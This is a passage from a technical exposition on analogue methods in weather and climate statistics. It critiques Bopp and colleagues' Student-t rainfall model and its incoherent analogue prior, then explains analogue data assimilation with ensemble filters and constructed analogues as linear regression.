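For the amounts, Bopp and colleagues first stretch the scale with the function log(eˣ − 1), so that positive amounts can take any value on the number line. The function hardly changes large amounts: 10 mm stays at 10. Small ones become negative, so 0.1 mm turns into about −2.3. On this scale, the rain on day t is

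Y_t(s) = γ_t + ψ(s)′β_t + σ_t ε_t(s).

The level γ_t and the bumps have the same role as before, but with separate values for the amounts. The last term is a Gaussian surface ε_t multiplied by a random factor σ_t that is the same across the whole map on a given day. The variance σ_t² has an inverse-gamma distribution, and averaging over it turns the Gaussian process into a Student-t process.

The shared factor matters for floods. Statisticians measure the link between extremes at two places by the probability that one exceeds a high quantile given that the other does:

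χ_u = P(W₂ > its u-quantile | W₁ > its u-quantile).

The limit of χ_u as u approaches 1 is the tail dependence. For a Gaussian process, this limit is zero whenever the correlation is below 1. If two gauges have a correlation of 0.5, then when one has its wettest day in 100, the other does too in about 13% of cases. For the wettest day in 1,000, the figure is about 5%, and it keeps falling for rarer days. A Gaussian model therefore treats the worst storms as increasingly local, which would underestimate the water reaching the river.

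In a Student-t process, a very large value at one gauge usually means that σ_t was large that day, so large values elsewhere are likely as well. The strength of this effect depends on the degrees of freedom. With 3 degrees of freedom and the same correlation of 0.5, the tail dependence is about 31%. With 30 degrees of freedom it is about 0.3%, and the process is Gaussian for practical purposes. Bopp and colleagues give the degrees of freedom a uniform prior between 0 and 30, which covers both cases, and estimate the value from the data.

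A single Student-t process would still treat every day's rain as the same kind of storm, so Bopp and colleagues use a mixture of five, each with its own correlation range, smoothness, scale and degrees of freedom. The probability that a day belongs to each process depends on that day's large-scale pressure and temperature patterns. One process could then describe broad bands of frontal rain and another scattered thunderstorms, although the processes need not correspond to recognisable types of weather.

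The fitted model matched the observed dependence well. For gauges 200 km apart, its χ_u agreed with the data at every plotted quantile, from the middle of the distribution upwards. The monthly maxima of gauges 400 km apart were still noticeably related in both the model and the data.

Another simplification, which may matter more, is that the model treats the wet-or-dry surface and the amount surface as independent. In real storms, rain tends to be light at the edge of the wet area and heavier towards the middle, but in this model a gauge just inside the edge is as likely to have a downpour as one at the centre.

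### The analogue prior

The levels γ_t tie one day to another. Bopp and colleagues give each of them what they call an analogue prior:

γ_t | all other levels ~ N( Σ_s w_ts γ_s , σ_γ² ).

Before the day's rain is observed, the model's prior places that day's level near a weighted average of the levels on days with similar weather. The prior has the same form in the model's two parts, rain occurrence and rain amounts, but each part has its own levels.

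Similarity depends on two variables, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (about 5.5 km up) and the temperature at the ground. Ten EOF coefficients describe each variable on the day itself and on each of the three days before it, so each state consists of 80 numbers. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel applied to the Euclidean distance between states. The model estimates the kernel's bandwidth, as in Iowa, but gives no weight to days further away than a fixed distance τ. Bopp and colleagues set τ so that an average of m days fall within it. A day with ordinary weather may therefore have far more than m analogues, and a day with unusual weather very few. If no past day lies within τ, the formula for the weights divides zero by zero and the prior mean is undefined.

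Suppose that three past days qualify, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and hidden levels of 8, 5 and 2 mm. The prior mean for the new day is

0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.9 mm,

and with σ_γ = 2 mm the level probably lies between about 2 and 10 mm. The model then draws a level from this distribution, picks one of the five storm processes, and draws a map of rain around that level.

### Why this is a weaker assumption

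A classical analogue forecast would reuse one of the three past days' rain maps or their weighted average, which assumes that similar weather brings the same amounts of rain to the same places. Bopp and colleagues call theirs a "weaker assumption", because they take only the general level from the analogues and model the rest with the random surfaces.

The model avoids two common problems with analogue forecasts. If three past days each had a 60-mm storm in a different valley, averaging them would give moderate rain in all three valleys, a pattern that occurred on none of those days. The Student-t process also has no upper limit, so it can produce more rain at a gauge than fell there on any of the analogue days.

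The weaker assumption also discards information. If a certain wind direction always brings the heaviest rain to the same hillsides, the old maps would show that pattern, but the level does not. The bumps β_t could in principle describe it, but each day's bumps have a prior centred on zero and are not informed by the analogues. So on a new day the published equations give every gauge the same expected level, even though the model's own map of very wet days shows the highest amounts in the north-east of the study region. This may not matter much for a question about the whole basin, but it would for a question about one town.

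The model has a similar weakness in representing persistence from day to day. Given the levels and the storm type, the surfaces on successive days are independent. The model can produce two wet days in a row because weather patterns, and hence the levels, persist, but it simulates a storm stalled over the same valley for two days only by chance. Bopp and colleagues mention rain over several days as a cause of floods, but their published checks cover single days and monthly maxima.

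### The test on seventeen springs

Bopp and colleagues used only April, May and June records from 174 rain gauges, fitting the model to data from 1986–2000 and holding out 2001–2017. They compared three versions. The first had no analogues, so the levels were independent from day to day. The second chose analogues by weather patterns over the continental United States, and the third by patterns over the region around Pennsylvania.

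They scored each version's forecasts of the largest amount of rain that any gauge recorded each day. The score was a tail-weighted CRPS, which counts only thresholds above the median of the observed rain.

| Test | No analogues | Continental matching | Local matching | Physical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 withheld gauges, 1986–2000 | 7.43 | 7.41 | 7.37 | 7.30 (reanalysis) |
| All 174 gauges, 2001–2017 | 20.9 | 16.3 | 11.8 | 13.7 (climate model) |

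In the held-out years, local matching scored 44% better than using no analogues and 14% better than a historical run of the LENS climate model. A second weighting, which brings in the higher thresholds gradually, gave the same ranking.

The score without analogues is very uncertain, ranging from 13.1 to 25.2. This contains the whole range for continental matching, 15.2 to 17.4, so the test does not establish that continental analogues help. Local matching, with a range of 11.2 to 12.5, is better than either, as Van den Dool's reasoning would suggest. Ten patterns for the whole country describe a great deal of weather over the Rockies and the Gulf coast that is of little use for predicting rain in Pennsylvania, and they capture less detail near the basin.

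The differences within the training period are tiny because the model learns a day's level mostly from that day's data, which come from 154 of the gauges. Suppose these gauges pin down the level to within a standard error of 1 mm, and σ_γ is 2 mm as above. Bayes' theorem weights the two sources by one over their variances, so the gauges get a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 80% and the analogues 20%. If the analogues' mean changed by 4 mm, the estimated level would move by only 0.8 mm. On a new day there are no gauge data, and the level would move by the full 4 mm. The two rows of the table cannot be compared, since the largest value among 174 gauges is usually higher, and harder to predict, than the largest among 20.

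### What the score rewards

The test compares the observed distribution of daily maxima over the whole period with each model's distribution. It does not check whether the model predicted heavy rain on the days when heavy rain fell. Suppose the maxima on four days were 0, 5, 10 and 40 mm, and a model predicted 40, 10, 5 and 0 mm. The model's distribution of maxima would be perfect even though every daily forecast was wrong.

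Comparing pooled distributions suits the purpose, because a climate simulation's weather on 14 May 2005 is unrelated to the real weather that day, and a flood planner needs to know how often 80 mm falls rather than when. But reordering the days leaves the pooled distribution unchanged, so predicting which days are wet does not improve the score, and the improvement from 20.9 to 11.8 does not show that the analogues can forecast. A model without analogues could have scored well if it had drawn its independent levels from the right distribution. Its poor and uncertain score suggests that it did not. The analogues may have been useful mainly because they kept the levels on new days within the range that had occurred in similar weather.

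The comparison with the climate model also favors the analogues. Bopp and colleagues assigned each gauge the rain in the simulation's nearest grid cell. A cell's value averages rain over a large area, so it is smoother than rain at a point, and many gauges share one cell. The largest of 174 such values will tend to be too low, and Bopp and colleagues note that climate models smooth out extremes. Quantile mapping would remove much of this error from a pooled distribution, but the test did not include it, so a 14% lead over the uncorrected simulation is modest evidence for the analogues.

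Within the training period, the reanalysis scored slightly better than all three versions. Bopp and colleagues describe local matching as competitive with the reanalysis, which is fair since the gap is 1%.

### Projections to 2100

Bopp and colleagues then applied the fitted model to LENS simulations for 2006 to 2100 under a high greenhouse-gas emissions scenario (RCP8.5). They described each simulated day using the same patterns as for the reanalysis, found its analogues among the real days in the library, drew a rain level, and then drew rain on a fine grid over three parts of the Susquehanna basin. For each spring, they recorded the largest one-day volume of rain over each part.

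The 95% bands rise slightly over the century in all three parts of the basin, but they are wide. Bopp and colleagues report high uncertainty and do not quantify the trend. They suggest using the simulated rainfall as input to a river flow model to estimate flooding.

They state that the projections hold only if the library is rich enough to match the future states. Its fifteen springs contain 1,365 days. Even if the weather around Pennsylvania varied in only five independent ways, by Van den Dool's formula a library of that size would be 95% certain to hold a match only if the criterion were so loose that two random days agreed in each of the five about 30% of the time. Warming makes the condition harder to meet, because temperature is one of the two variables matched.

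The published model does not indicate when the condition has failed. It gives the level the same variance σ_γ² for any new day whose analogues lie within τ, whether there are 40 close ones or one near the cut-off. The wide bands therefore include no extra width for poor matches.

### Do the daily statements fit together?

The analogue prior specifies the distribution of each day's level given all the others. As with the Iowa likelihood, these conditional distributions make a proper Bayesian model only if they all follow from a single joint distribution.

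Julian Besag worked out the condition for normal distributions in 1974, in a paper on data from neighbouring sites. Ver Hoef, Hanks and Hooten (2017), in *On the Relationship between Conditional (CAR) and Simultaneous (SAR) Autoregressive Models*, restate it. If the level on day t has conditional variance σ_t² and puts weight w_ts on day s, then for every pair of days

w_ts / σ_t² = w_st / σ_s².

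The logarithm of a joint density has a single coefficient on the product γ_t γ_s. Expanding the square in day t's conditional density gives this coefficient as w_ts/σ_t², and day s's density gives it as w_st/σ_s², so the two must be equal. Since Bopp and colleagues use the same variance σ_γ² for every day, the weights must be symmetric, with w_ts = w_st.

The kernel values are symmetric, because the distance from Monday to Thursday equals the distance from Thursday to Monday. Dividing each day's values by their sum removes this symmetry. For example, if day A resembles B and B resembles C, both with a kernel value of 0.6, but A and C are too far apart to count, then B's values have a larger sum than A's. The normalized value from B to A is therefore smaller than the one from A to B.

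| Day | Kernel values | Sum | Weights after dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: 0.6 | 0.6 | B: 1 |
| B | A: 0.6, C: 0.6 | 1.2 | A: 0.5, C: 0.5 |
| C | B: 0.6 | 0.6 | B: 1 |

Day B has a weight of 1 in the conditional mean for day A, but A has a weight of only 0.5 in the conditional mean for B. With a common variance, the conditional distribution for A requires the coefficient of γ_A γ_B in the log joint density to be 1/σ_γ², and the one for B requires it to be half that. No joint distribution, normal or otherwise, satisfies both. The weights would match only if every two linked days had the same sum of kernel values, which will practically never happen in a library of 1,365 days.

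Bopp and colleagues give the same prior and sampling steps in the 2019 preprint and the 2020 journal article. Neither the article nor its appendix mentions the symmetry condition or a joint prior for the levels. The waterfowl model has the same gap, since it also predicts each year from all the others with weights that add up to one.

### What goes wrong without a joint distribution

The MCMC algorithm still runs despite the contradiction because it updates one level at a time from its conditional distribution. However, the distribution it converges to can depend on the order of the updates.

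For example, suppose day A puts 80% of its weight on B, day B puts 40% of its weight on A, and all the other days have levels fixed at zero. If the sampler runs without the rain data and alternates between the two days for a long time, the correlation between their levels is 0.67 immediately after each update of A and 0.48 immediately after each update of B. In a valid model the two correlations would be equal, because both would come from the same joint distribution.

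The step that updates σ_γ² has a related fault. It uses the same kind of pseudo-likelihood as the Iowa model, applied now to hidden levels instead of observed soil moisture. (The printed formula also has n, elsewhere the number of gauges, where the number of days belongs. This is probably a misprint. If the computer code had the same slip, it would make σ_γ² several times too large.)

Ecologists have often made the same mistake. Bardos, Guillera-Arroita and Wintle (2015), in *Valid auto-models for spatially autocorrelated occupancy and abundance data*, examined models that predict whether a species is present at a site partly from a weighted average of its neighbours. These averages break Besag's condition for the same reason, and a widely used software package computed them by default. In a census of red deer, the invalid weights caused only small errors in the full data set but larger ones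 in geographic subsamples. In simulated data with known answers, valid weights recovered the true values closely, whereas earlier studies with invalid weights had produced badly wrong estimates.

On a regular grid, the asymmetry is confined to the boundary, because only edge sites have fewer neighbours. Among days of weather, nearly every pair is asymmetric, which suggests a larger effect in the rainfall model. But the gauges largely determine the levels on the training days, so the prior has little influence on them. The prediction for a new day is also well defined once the past levels are known, because no past day depends on the new one. The asymmetry should therefore mostly affect the bandwidth and σ_γ², which control how strongly the analogues influence the prediction.

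The argument does not affect the held-out scores, which measure what the algorithm produced, whatever its theoretical standing. It does weaken the claim to a coherent account of uncertainty. Bopp and colleagues present their use of a hierarchical Bayesian model with the full likelihood of the data as an advantage over earlier analogue methods. But without a joint prior, the levels strictly speaking have no posterior, so the sampler's output cannot be draws from one.

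### The standard repair

The usual remedy keeps the normalised weights and gives up the common variance. Let K_t be the sum of the kernel values for day t, and set

σ_t² = σ² / K_t.

Then w_ts/σ_t² equals (k_ts/K_t) × (K_t/σ²) = k_ts/σ², where k_ts is the kernel value, and this is the same in both directions. In the three-day example, day B now has half the variance of A and C, and the coefficient of γ_A γ_B is 0.6/σ² from either side. For a fixed bandwidth, the joint density is proportional to

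exp( −(1/2σ²) Σ k_ts (γ_t − γ_s)² ),

with the sum over all pairs of days. It says that days with similar weather should have similar levels, and the closer the match the more strongly it says so. Each pair appears once, so the double counting disappears too. Since the bandwidth is itself unknown, the sampler would also have to include the factor in front of this expression, which changes with the bandwidth.

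Statisticians call this an intrinsic conditional autoregressive model. Adding 10 mm to every level leaves its density unchanged, so the density does not add up to a finite total and, as Ver Hoef and colleagues note, the model has no covariance matrix. This is usually harmless when there are data, since the gauge readings determine the overall level. But when groups of days have no analogues in common, each group can drift separately, so the model needs some care. Multiplying the weighted average by a factor ρ slightly below 1 makes the distribution an ordinary one. *Graph-based Multivariate Conditional Autoregressive Models* (2014) gives both forms and uses the name "proper" for the version with ρ below 1.

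Besides satisfying the theorem, the repair would make the variance of a new day's level depend on how many analogues it had and how close they were. With 20 analogues, each with a kernel value of 0.5, K is 10. With a single analogue at 0.1, K is 0.1, and the standard deviation is ten times as large. A simulated day in 2090 that resembles almost nothing in the library would get a very wide forecast, a warning that the published projections lack.

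Ten times may well be too much. Uneven variances are a known weakness of the intrinsic model, and *A proposal for homoscedastic modelling with conditional auto-regressive distributions* (2025) modifies the model to make the variances more equal. Predicting each day only from earlier days would avoid the problem altogether, as it would have in Iowa, but the first springs in the library would then have very few analogues.

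## Analogues as the forecast step in Bayesian filtering

The Iowa and Pennsylvania models let years or days predict one another in both directions, which left them without a proper joint distribution. A filter avoids this problem because it works forward in time, and each state depends only on the one before it. Weather centres use filters for data assimilation, which means estimating the current state of the atmosphere or ocean from a forecast and a set of incomplete, noisy measurements. Each cycle applies Bayes' theorem once, with the forecast distribution as the prior and the new measurement supplying the likelihood. The posterior is the starting point for the next forecast.

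A physical model normally makes the forecast, but Lguensat, Tandeo and colleagues (2017) used analogues instead in *The Analog Data Assimilation*. Two groups had already tried the idea on a small scale. Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues (2015) tested it on a three-variable toy system in *Combining analog method and ensemble data assimilation*, and Hamilton, Berry and Sauer independently developed the Kalman-Takens filter in 2016. That filter, described in *Kalman-Takens filtering in the presence of dynamical noise* (2016), represents the state by an embedding and uses a local approximation in place of the unknown equations.

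### One cycle of a filter

Suppose the forecast for some quantity is 10 with a variance of 4, and an instrument with an error variance of 1 reads 13. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' theorem weights the two values by one over their variances, as it did with the gauges and the analogues in Pennsylvania. In a filter, the weight on the measurement is called the Kalman gain:

gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

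posterior mean = 10 + 0.8 × (13 − 10) = 12.4

posterior variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The posterior variance of 0.8 is smaller than that of either source. If the system then doubles small differences before the next measurement, the variance grows to 2² × 0.8 = 3.2. If the forecasting method's own errors add another 0.8, the next forecast again has a variance of 4.

The result depends heavily on the forecast variance. If it were 0.25 instead of 4, the gain would be 0.2 and the posterior mean would be 10.6, with a variance of 0.2. The filter would give little weight to an accurate instrument, and its estimate would be four posterior standard deviations below 12.4.

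### Replacing the model with a library

Filters rest on a state-space model, which consists of two equations:

x(t) = M[x(t−1), η(t)]

y(t) = H x(t) + ε(t).

Here x(t) is the true state, M is the physical model, η is the model's random error, y(t) contains the measurements and ε is the instrument error, with covariance R. The matrix H selects the variables the instruments measure. If they record only the first of three variables, H is [1, 0, 0].

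Lguensat and colleagues keep the second equation and replace M in the first with an analogue forecast A. The library pairs each past state a_k with its successor s_k, the state one step later. It can come from observations or old model runs, so a centre that cannot afford to run a model could reuse another centre's output.

For a given state x, the method finds the K nearest past states and gives them kernel weights w_k that add up to one. The forecast mean then takes one of three forms:

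- The weighted mean of the successors, Σ w_k s_k, as in the Iowa model.
- The present state plus the weighted mean of the increments, x + Σ w_k (s_k − a_k).
- The value at x of a straight line (or its equivalent in several variables) fitted to the pairs by weighted least squares.

The forecast covariance is the weighted covariance of the neighbours' successors if the forecast uses their weighted mean, the covariance of the increments if it uses increments, and the covariance of the residuals if it uses regression. The method then draws the next state from a normal distribution with the forecast mean and covariance, or picks one neighbour at random, with probability w_k, and uses that neighbour's successor, increment or residual.

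For example, suppose a quantity is 10 today and follows the rule "double it and subtract 8", which the forecaster doesn't know. Tomorrow's value will be 12. The three nearest past values are 10.5, 11 and 11.5, and they were followed by 13, 14 and 15. The forecaster gives them equal weights.

| Forecast | Mean | Error | Variance from the neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 14 | 2 | 0.67 |
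| Weighted increments | 13 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Local regression | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The regression is exact here because the rule is a straight line. It also extrapolates correctly to 10, although all three neighbours are higher.

### What the neighbours' scatter measures

Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2020), in *Using local dynamics to explain analog forecasting of chaotic systems*, derive such errors for any smooth deterministic system. Let x₀ be the present state and μ₀ the weighted mean of its analogues. The Jacobian J is the matrix that describes how small differences in the present state grow or shrink by the forecast time. In the example it is simply 2. Let δ be the error that arises if the library comes from a slightly different system. To first order, the errors of the mean forecasts are

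- weighted mean: δ + J(μ₀ − x₀)
- weighted increments: δ + (J − I)(μ₀ − x₀)
- local regression: δ,

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, μ₀ − x₀ is 1, which gives errors of 2, 1 and 0. The regression removes the second term because its slope estimates J. The increments remove most of it at short lead times, when the state has hardly changed and J is close to I. With one variable, they beat the weighted mean only if J is above one half, so they do worse where the system quickly forgets small differences.

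By the same analysis, if the analogues have covariance P₀, their successors have covariance of about J P₀ Jᵀ. In the example, the variance grows from 0.17 for the analogues to 2² × 0.17 ≈ 0.67 for the successors. Where trajectories diverge quickly, the successors spread out and the forecast correctly becomes less certain.

Analog data assimilation assumes that this scatter is as large as the forecasting method's own error. For the weighted mean, this assumption can be badly wrong. If the three neighbours had been 9.5, 10 and 10.5, the variance would again have been 0.67, but the forecast would have been exactly right. A common state usually has neighbours on all sides. With 50 neighbours scattered randomly around it, the mean forecast typically misses by only about a seventh of their standard deviation, so the stated uncertainty is far too large. An extreme state has neighbours mostly on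 one side, so the stated uncertainty may be too small.

The assumption suits the regression better. When the rule is gently curved, the regression's error and residuals both grow with the curvature and with the square of the distance to the neighbours. If one variable follows a quadratic rule and the neighbours are normally distributed around the present state, the standard deviation of the residuals is about 1.4 times the error.

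No version can detect δ, because every successor shares it. If the library comes from a model that warms the sea too quickly, the successors will be close together but too warm. Tandeo and Zhen (2020), in *Application of Analog Data Assimilation to Simulated/Real Sea-Surface Height Interpolation*, warn that analogue forecasts can have a huge model error because the library acts as a hidden model.

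The regression also needs at least as many analogues as there are variables. Platzer and colleagues tested it with 9 analogues on a chaotic system of 8 variables. In one example, the root-mean-square error of the estimated Jacobian was 2.66. Reducing the analogues to their leading EOFs cut the error to 0.19, and forecasting each variable from only the five nearest variables cut it to 0.095. Their theory also requires a library that is dense around the present state and a lead time short enough that neighbouring trajectories have not yet separated completely.

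### Updating the ensemble

The ensemble Kalman filter represents the forecast distribution by a set of members, for example 8, 10 and 12, which have a mean of 10 and a variance of 4. In the forecast step, the method finds separate analogues for each member and draws that member's next state from them. The new ensemble's spread therefore comes from the uncertainty left after the previous update, which the dynamics stretch or shrink (the 3.2 in the cycle above), and from the neighbours' scatter (the 0.8).

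The update computes the gain from the ensemble's covariance P and moves each member:

K = P Hᵀ (H P Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

new xᵢ = xᵢ + K (y − yᵢ),

where K is now the gain and yᵢ is a simulated measurement of member i, including a random instrument error. Without these random errors, a reading of 13 would move the members to 12, 12.4 and 12.8. The mean would be right, but the variance would be only 0.16. The random errors add 0.8² × 1 = 0.64 on average, which gives the correct 0.8. When there are several variables, P also contains the covariances between them, so a measurement of one variable corrects the others.

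The particle filter keeps the members unchanged and weights each by the likelihood of the measurement, without assuming a normal distribution. For a reading of 13, the members 8, 10 and 12 get weights of about 0, 0.02 and 0.98. The filter then draws a new ensemble according to these weights, which will probably be three copies of 12. The next analogue forecast separates the copies again because it makes a separate random draw for each. According to *Ensemble Controlled-Flow Filtering for Implicit Data Assimilation* (2026), ensemble filters differ mainly in how they turn the forecast ensemble into the posterior one.

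Lguensat and colleagues also use a smoother, which starts from the last estimate and works backwards, correcting each earlier estimate with later measurements. This improves reconstructions of the past but not forecasts.

Lguensat and colleagues compute a posterior only for the states. They fix the number of analogues at 50 and set the bandwidth from the median distance to those analogues, without putting priors on either.

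### Tests on Lorenz's toy atmospheres

Lguensat and colleagues tested the method on two chaotic systems devised by Lorenz. Lorenz-63 has three variables. For Lorenz-96, they used 40 variables arranged in a circle, like weather at points along a line of latitude. The true state is known in both systems, so the errors can be computed exactly. The simulated observations had an error variance of 2 (a standard deviation of 1.41).

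In Lorenz-63, the filters used 100 members and observations of only the first variable, at intervals corresponding to six hours of real weather. The error fell as the library grew from the equivalent of about a month to about 85 years. The particle filter performed better than the ensemble Kalman filter, and the smoother performed better than both.

The method also worked with noisy libraries. Lguensat and colleagues tested it using local regression and a library equivalent to about eight years, with noise added to the library's transitions. With a noise variance of 0.5, the root-mean-square errors were 1.93 for the ensemble Kalman filter, 1.65 for the particle filter and 1.23 for the smoother. With a variance of 2, they rose to 2.68, 2.31 and 2.14.

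Another experiment gives an idea of how much error δ adds. Lguensat and colleagues built three libraries from versions of Lorenz-63 with different parameters, only one of which matched the system that produced the measurements. The particle filter had an error of 1.21 with the correct library and 1.42 with only the two wrong ones. With all three combined, the error was 1.29, and most particles came from the correct library about 60% of the time. A filter given several libraries can therefore use the measurements to favour the right one. The measurements also limited the error from the wrong libraries, but a forecast several days ahead would have no new measurements to correct it.

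Lorenz-96 is harder because 40 variables are too many for a direct search. By Van den Dool's formula, finding 50 close analogues of the whole state would take a library of about 10³⁵ entries, if two random states agree in any one variable 15% of the time. Lguensat and colleagues therefore forecast each variable from analogues of only that variable and its two neighbours on either side. This reduces the requirement to about two million entries, and their library held about a million. With 1,000 members and measurements of 20 of the 40 variables, the errors were:

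| Method | Weighted mean | Weighted increments | Local regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 1.83 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| Smoother | 1.32 | 1.29 | 0.97 |
| Particle filter | 3.17 | 4.22 | 4.46 |

With local regression, the ensemble Kalman filter estimated all 40 variables, including the 20 that weren't measured, with errors about as large as the measurement errors. The particle filter failed, doing roughly as well as always guessing the average. That guess would have a root-mean-square error of about 3.6, the natural standard deviation of the Lorenz-96 variables. A particle has to fit all 20 measurements to keep much weight, and very few do. Changing the number of particles and analogues didn't solve the problem.

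All these scores measure the error of the mean estimate. Lguensat and colleagues plot 95% intervals for Lorenz-63 but do not count how often the truth falls inside them, so the tests provide little evidence that the neighbours' scatter gives the right uncertainty.

### Maps of the sea surface

Satellites measure the height of the sea only along narrow tracks, so oceanographers must fill the gaps between them. The standard method, optimal interpolation, uses the same update formula as the Kalman filter but with a covariance fixed in advance, so its estimated uncertainty depends on where the satellites passed and not on the state of the sea.

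Lguensat, Huynh Viet and colleagues compared the two methods in the South China Sea in *Data-Driven Interpolation of Sea Level Anomalies Using Analog Data Assimilation* (2019). They took 34 years of output from an ocean model, used the first 33 as the library and treated the last as the truth, which they sampled along the real tracks of four satellites. Optimal interpolation supplied the broad pattern, and analogues supplied the finer detail in overlapping patches 2° wide, each described by 15 EOFs. The table gives root-mean-square errors in centimetres, with local regression used for the patches.

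| Simulated instrument error | Optimal interpolation | Analogues, whole region | Analogues, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 cm | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 cm | 6.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

The first row is the fairest comparison. Adding 3 cm of instrument error raised the interpolation's error from 2.6 to 6.6 cm. If the settings stayed the same, the noise contributed √(6.6² − 2.6²) ≈ 6.1 cm, about twice the instrument error. An interpolation that averages several readings should reduce noise, so the settings probably suited nearly perfect measurements. The analogue method is just as sensitive to its settings. Its error at the 3-cm noise level rose to 7.6 cm when the assumed instrument error was only 0.1 mm, but Lguensat and colleagues tried several values and used a much better one.

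The advantage is smaller against a well-tuned competitor. *An adaptive optimal interpolation based on analog forecasting* compares the methods on a simulated Gulf of Mexico. The reconstructions were about equally accurate, but the analogues needed no tuning and recovered faster changes. The analogue method's standard deviation also varied with the state of the sea, so it was a better guide to the quality of the map.

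Tandeo and Zhen applied the method to real satellite data for the Gulf of Mexico from December 2015 to May 2016, using local regression, 1,000 members and 100 EOFs of sea height and temperature. They compared the resulting maps with a version of the standard DUACS maps made by optimal interpolation from two satellites, and checked both against satellite measurements that neither method had used. In units of the instrument's standard error, the root-mean-square difference was 1.23 for the analogue maps and 1.38 for the DUACS maps. Removing the instrument's own error, which is 1 in these units, leaves √(1.23² − 1) ≈ 0.72 and √(1.38² − 1) ≈ 0.95, so the analogue maps had about 25% less error. With 50 EOFs, the analogue maps were worse than the DUACS maps.

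This result is open to serious doubt because Tandeo and Zhen do not say that they removed the test months from their 1998–2018 map library. If they left those months in, the search could have found the same days it was meant to reconstruct, in maps that probably included data from the withheld satellites.

Clouds leave similar gaps in satellite maps of sea temperature. In *Spatio-Temporal Interpolation of Cloudy SST Fields Using Conditional Analog Data Assimilation*, Fablet, Huynh Viet and colleagues (2018) report errors up to 40% to 50% lower than those of standard interpolation methods. But in *Sea surface temperature prediction and reconstruction using patch-level neural network representations* (2018), neural networks beat analogues off South Africa in both forecasting and filling gaps, with gains over other data-driven methods of up to 50% in the most changeable waters.

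### Analogues alongside a physical model

Later work often gives analogues a smaller role. In *Analog ensemble data assimilation and a method for constructing analogs* (2020), a physical model makes a single forecast and analogues provide only the spread around it. Suppose the forecast is 10 and the most similar states in the library are 7, 9 and 11. Subtracting their mean of 9 and adding the forecast gives 8, 10 and 12, an ensemble with a variance of 4 from one model run. The paper also uses a neural network to construct new analogues when the library has too few. *Machine Learning Techniques to Construct Patched Analog Ensembles for Data Assimilation* (2021) builds on the same ensemble method.

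Here the scatter is an even less direct measure of forecast error. A library ten times as long would contain closer neighbours and give a smaller variance, although the model's forecast would be no better. The forecaster would need to match the scatter to past errors, either by rescaling it or by choosing the number of neighbours.

Sun, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *An Analog Offline EnKF for Paleoclimate Data Assimilation*, use analogues to reconstruct past climates. For each date, they pick the prior ensemble from a long climate simulation by comparing the simulation with proxy observations, indirect records of past climate such as tree rings. In tests on another of Lorenz's systems, this method had smaller errors than a filter that reran the model at every cycle, and it needed much less computation. But if the filter uses the same proxies to select the prior and to update it, it counts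 their evidence twice, which would make the posterior too narrow.

Other researchers have replaced the neighbour search with a trained model. *Model free data assimilation with Takens embedding* (2024) learns a substitute for the equations in advance, from example trajectories of both the states and the measurements. In a talk surveying machine learning in data assimilation, Bocquet (2026) listed analogue ensembles among the aids for estimating uncertainty.

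*Formulation and Learning Of The Forecasting Problem* (2026) notes that analogue methods, including recent kernel versions, have not yet succeeded in large-scale data assimilation and forecasting. It attributes the limited use of Lorenz's original approach mainly to a lack of data and to the discontinuity of its forecasts. A tiny change in the present state can change which past state is the nearest neighbour, making the forecast jump.

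## Kernel analogue forecasting and its links to regression

Averaging many analogues with smooth kernel weights removes the jumps of a nearest-neighbour forecast and gives the forecast a clear statistical meaning. If the same state x had occurred thousands of times, the single value c with the smallest average squared error would be the mean of what followed, because that error equals the variance of the outcomes plus (mean − c)². The best single-valued forecast under squared error is therefore the conditional expectation E(y | x), the mean of the distribution f(y | x). Estimating this function from past pairs of states and outcomes is called regression. The weighted mean of analogues is one such estimate, and Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed the same formula for general statistical use in 1964.

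### Constructed analogues are linear regression

Van den Dool's constructed analogue looks quite different from regression. The forecaster finds weights a_j that bring the combination Σ a_j x_j of past states as close as possible to the present state x, then applies the same weights to the states that followed. For example, van den Dool reproduced the map of US soil moisture at the end of March 1998 from the maps of 66 earlier years. The largest weights were 0.20 for 1993, 0.16 for 1983 and −0.16 for 1965, and most of the others were below 0.1 in size. A negative weight reverses a year's pattern, so a year with the opposite pattern is as useful as a similar one.

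In *Constructed Analogue Prediction of the East Central Tropical Pacific SST*, Van den Dool applied the method to the very strong El Niño of late 1997. He described the previous year with 20 numbers, the coefficients of the leading five EOFs of global sea temperature in each of four seasons, and found weights for 40 past years. The largest positive weight went to 1987, and the largest negative weights went to 1975 and 1973, when the tropical Pacific had been cooling instead of warming. He forecast that ocean temperatures would return to normal by late spring 1998 and fall below normal by autumn, and a La Niña did follow.

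Tippett and DelSole (2013), in *Constructed Analogs and Linear Regression*, showed that standard versions of this method give exactly the same forecasts as linear regression. Let the rows of X be the past states and y the outcomes that followed, all as anomalies. Regression gives the coefficients b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy and the forecast xᵀb. Regrouping the terms gives

xᵀb = aᵀy, with a = X(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

The weights a satisfy Xᵀa = x, so they reproduce the present state exactly, and no other weights that do so have a smaller sum of squares. They are the weights of a constructed analogue. In an invented example with one predictor, the present state is 3:

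| Past year | State | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −4 | −0.5 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |

The weighted states sum to 3, as they should, and the weighted outcomes sum to 4.5. A regression line through the same three points has a slope of 1.5 and also gives 4.5. An ordinary average of analogues cannot produce this value, because it is larger than any outcome on record.

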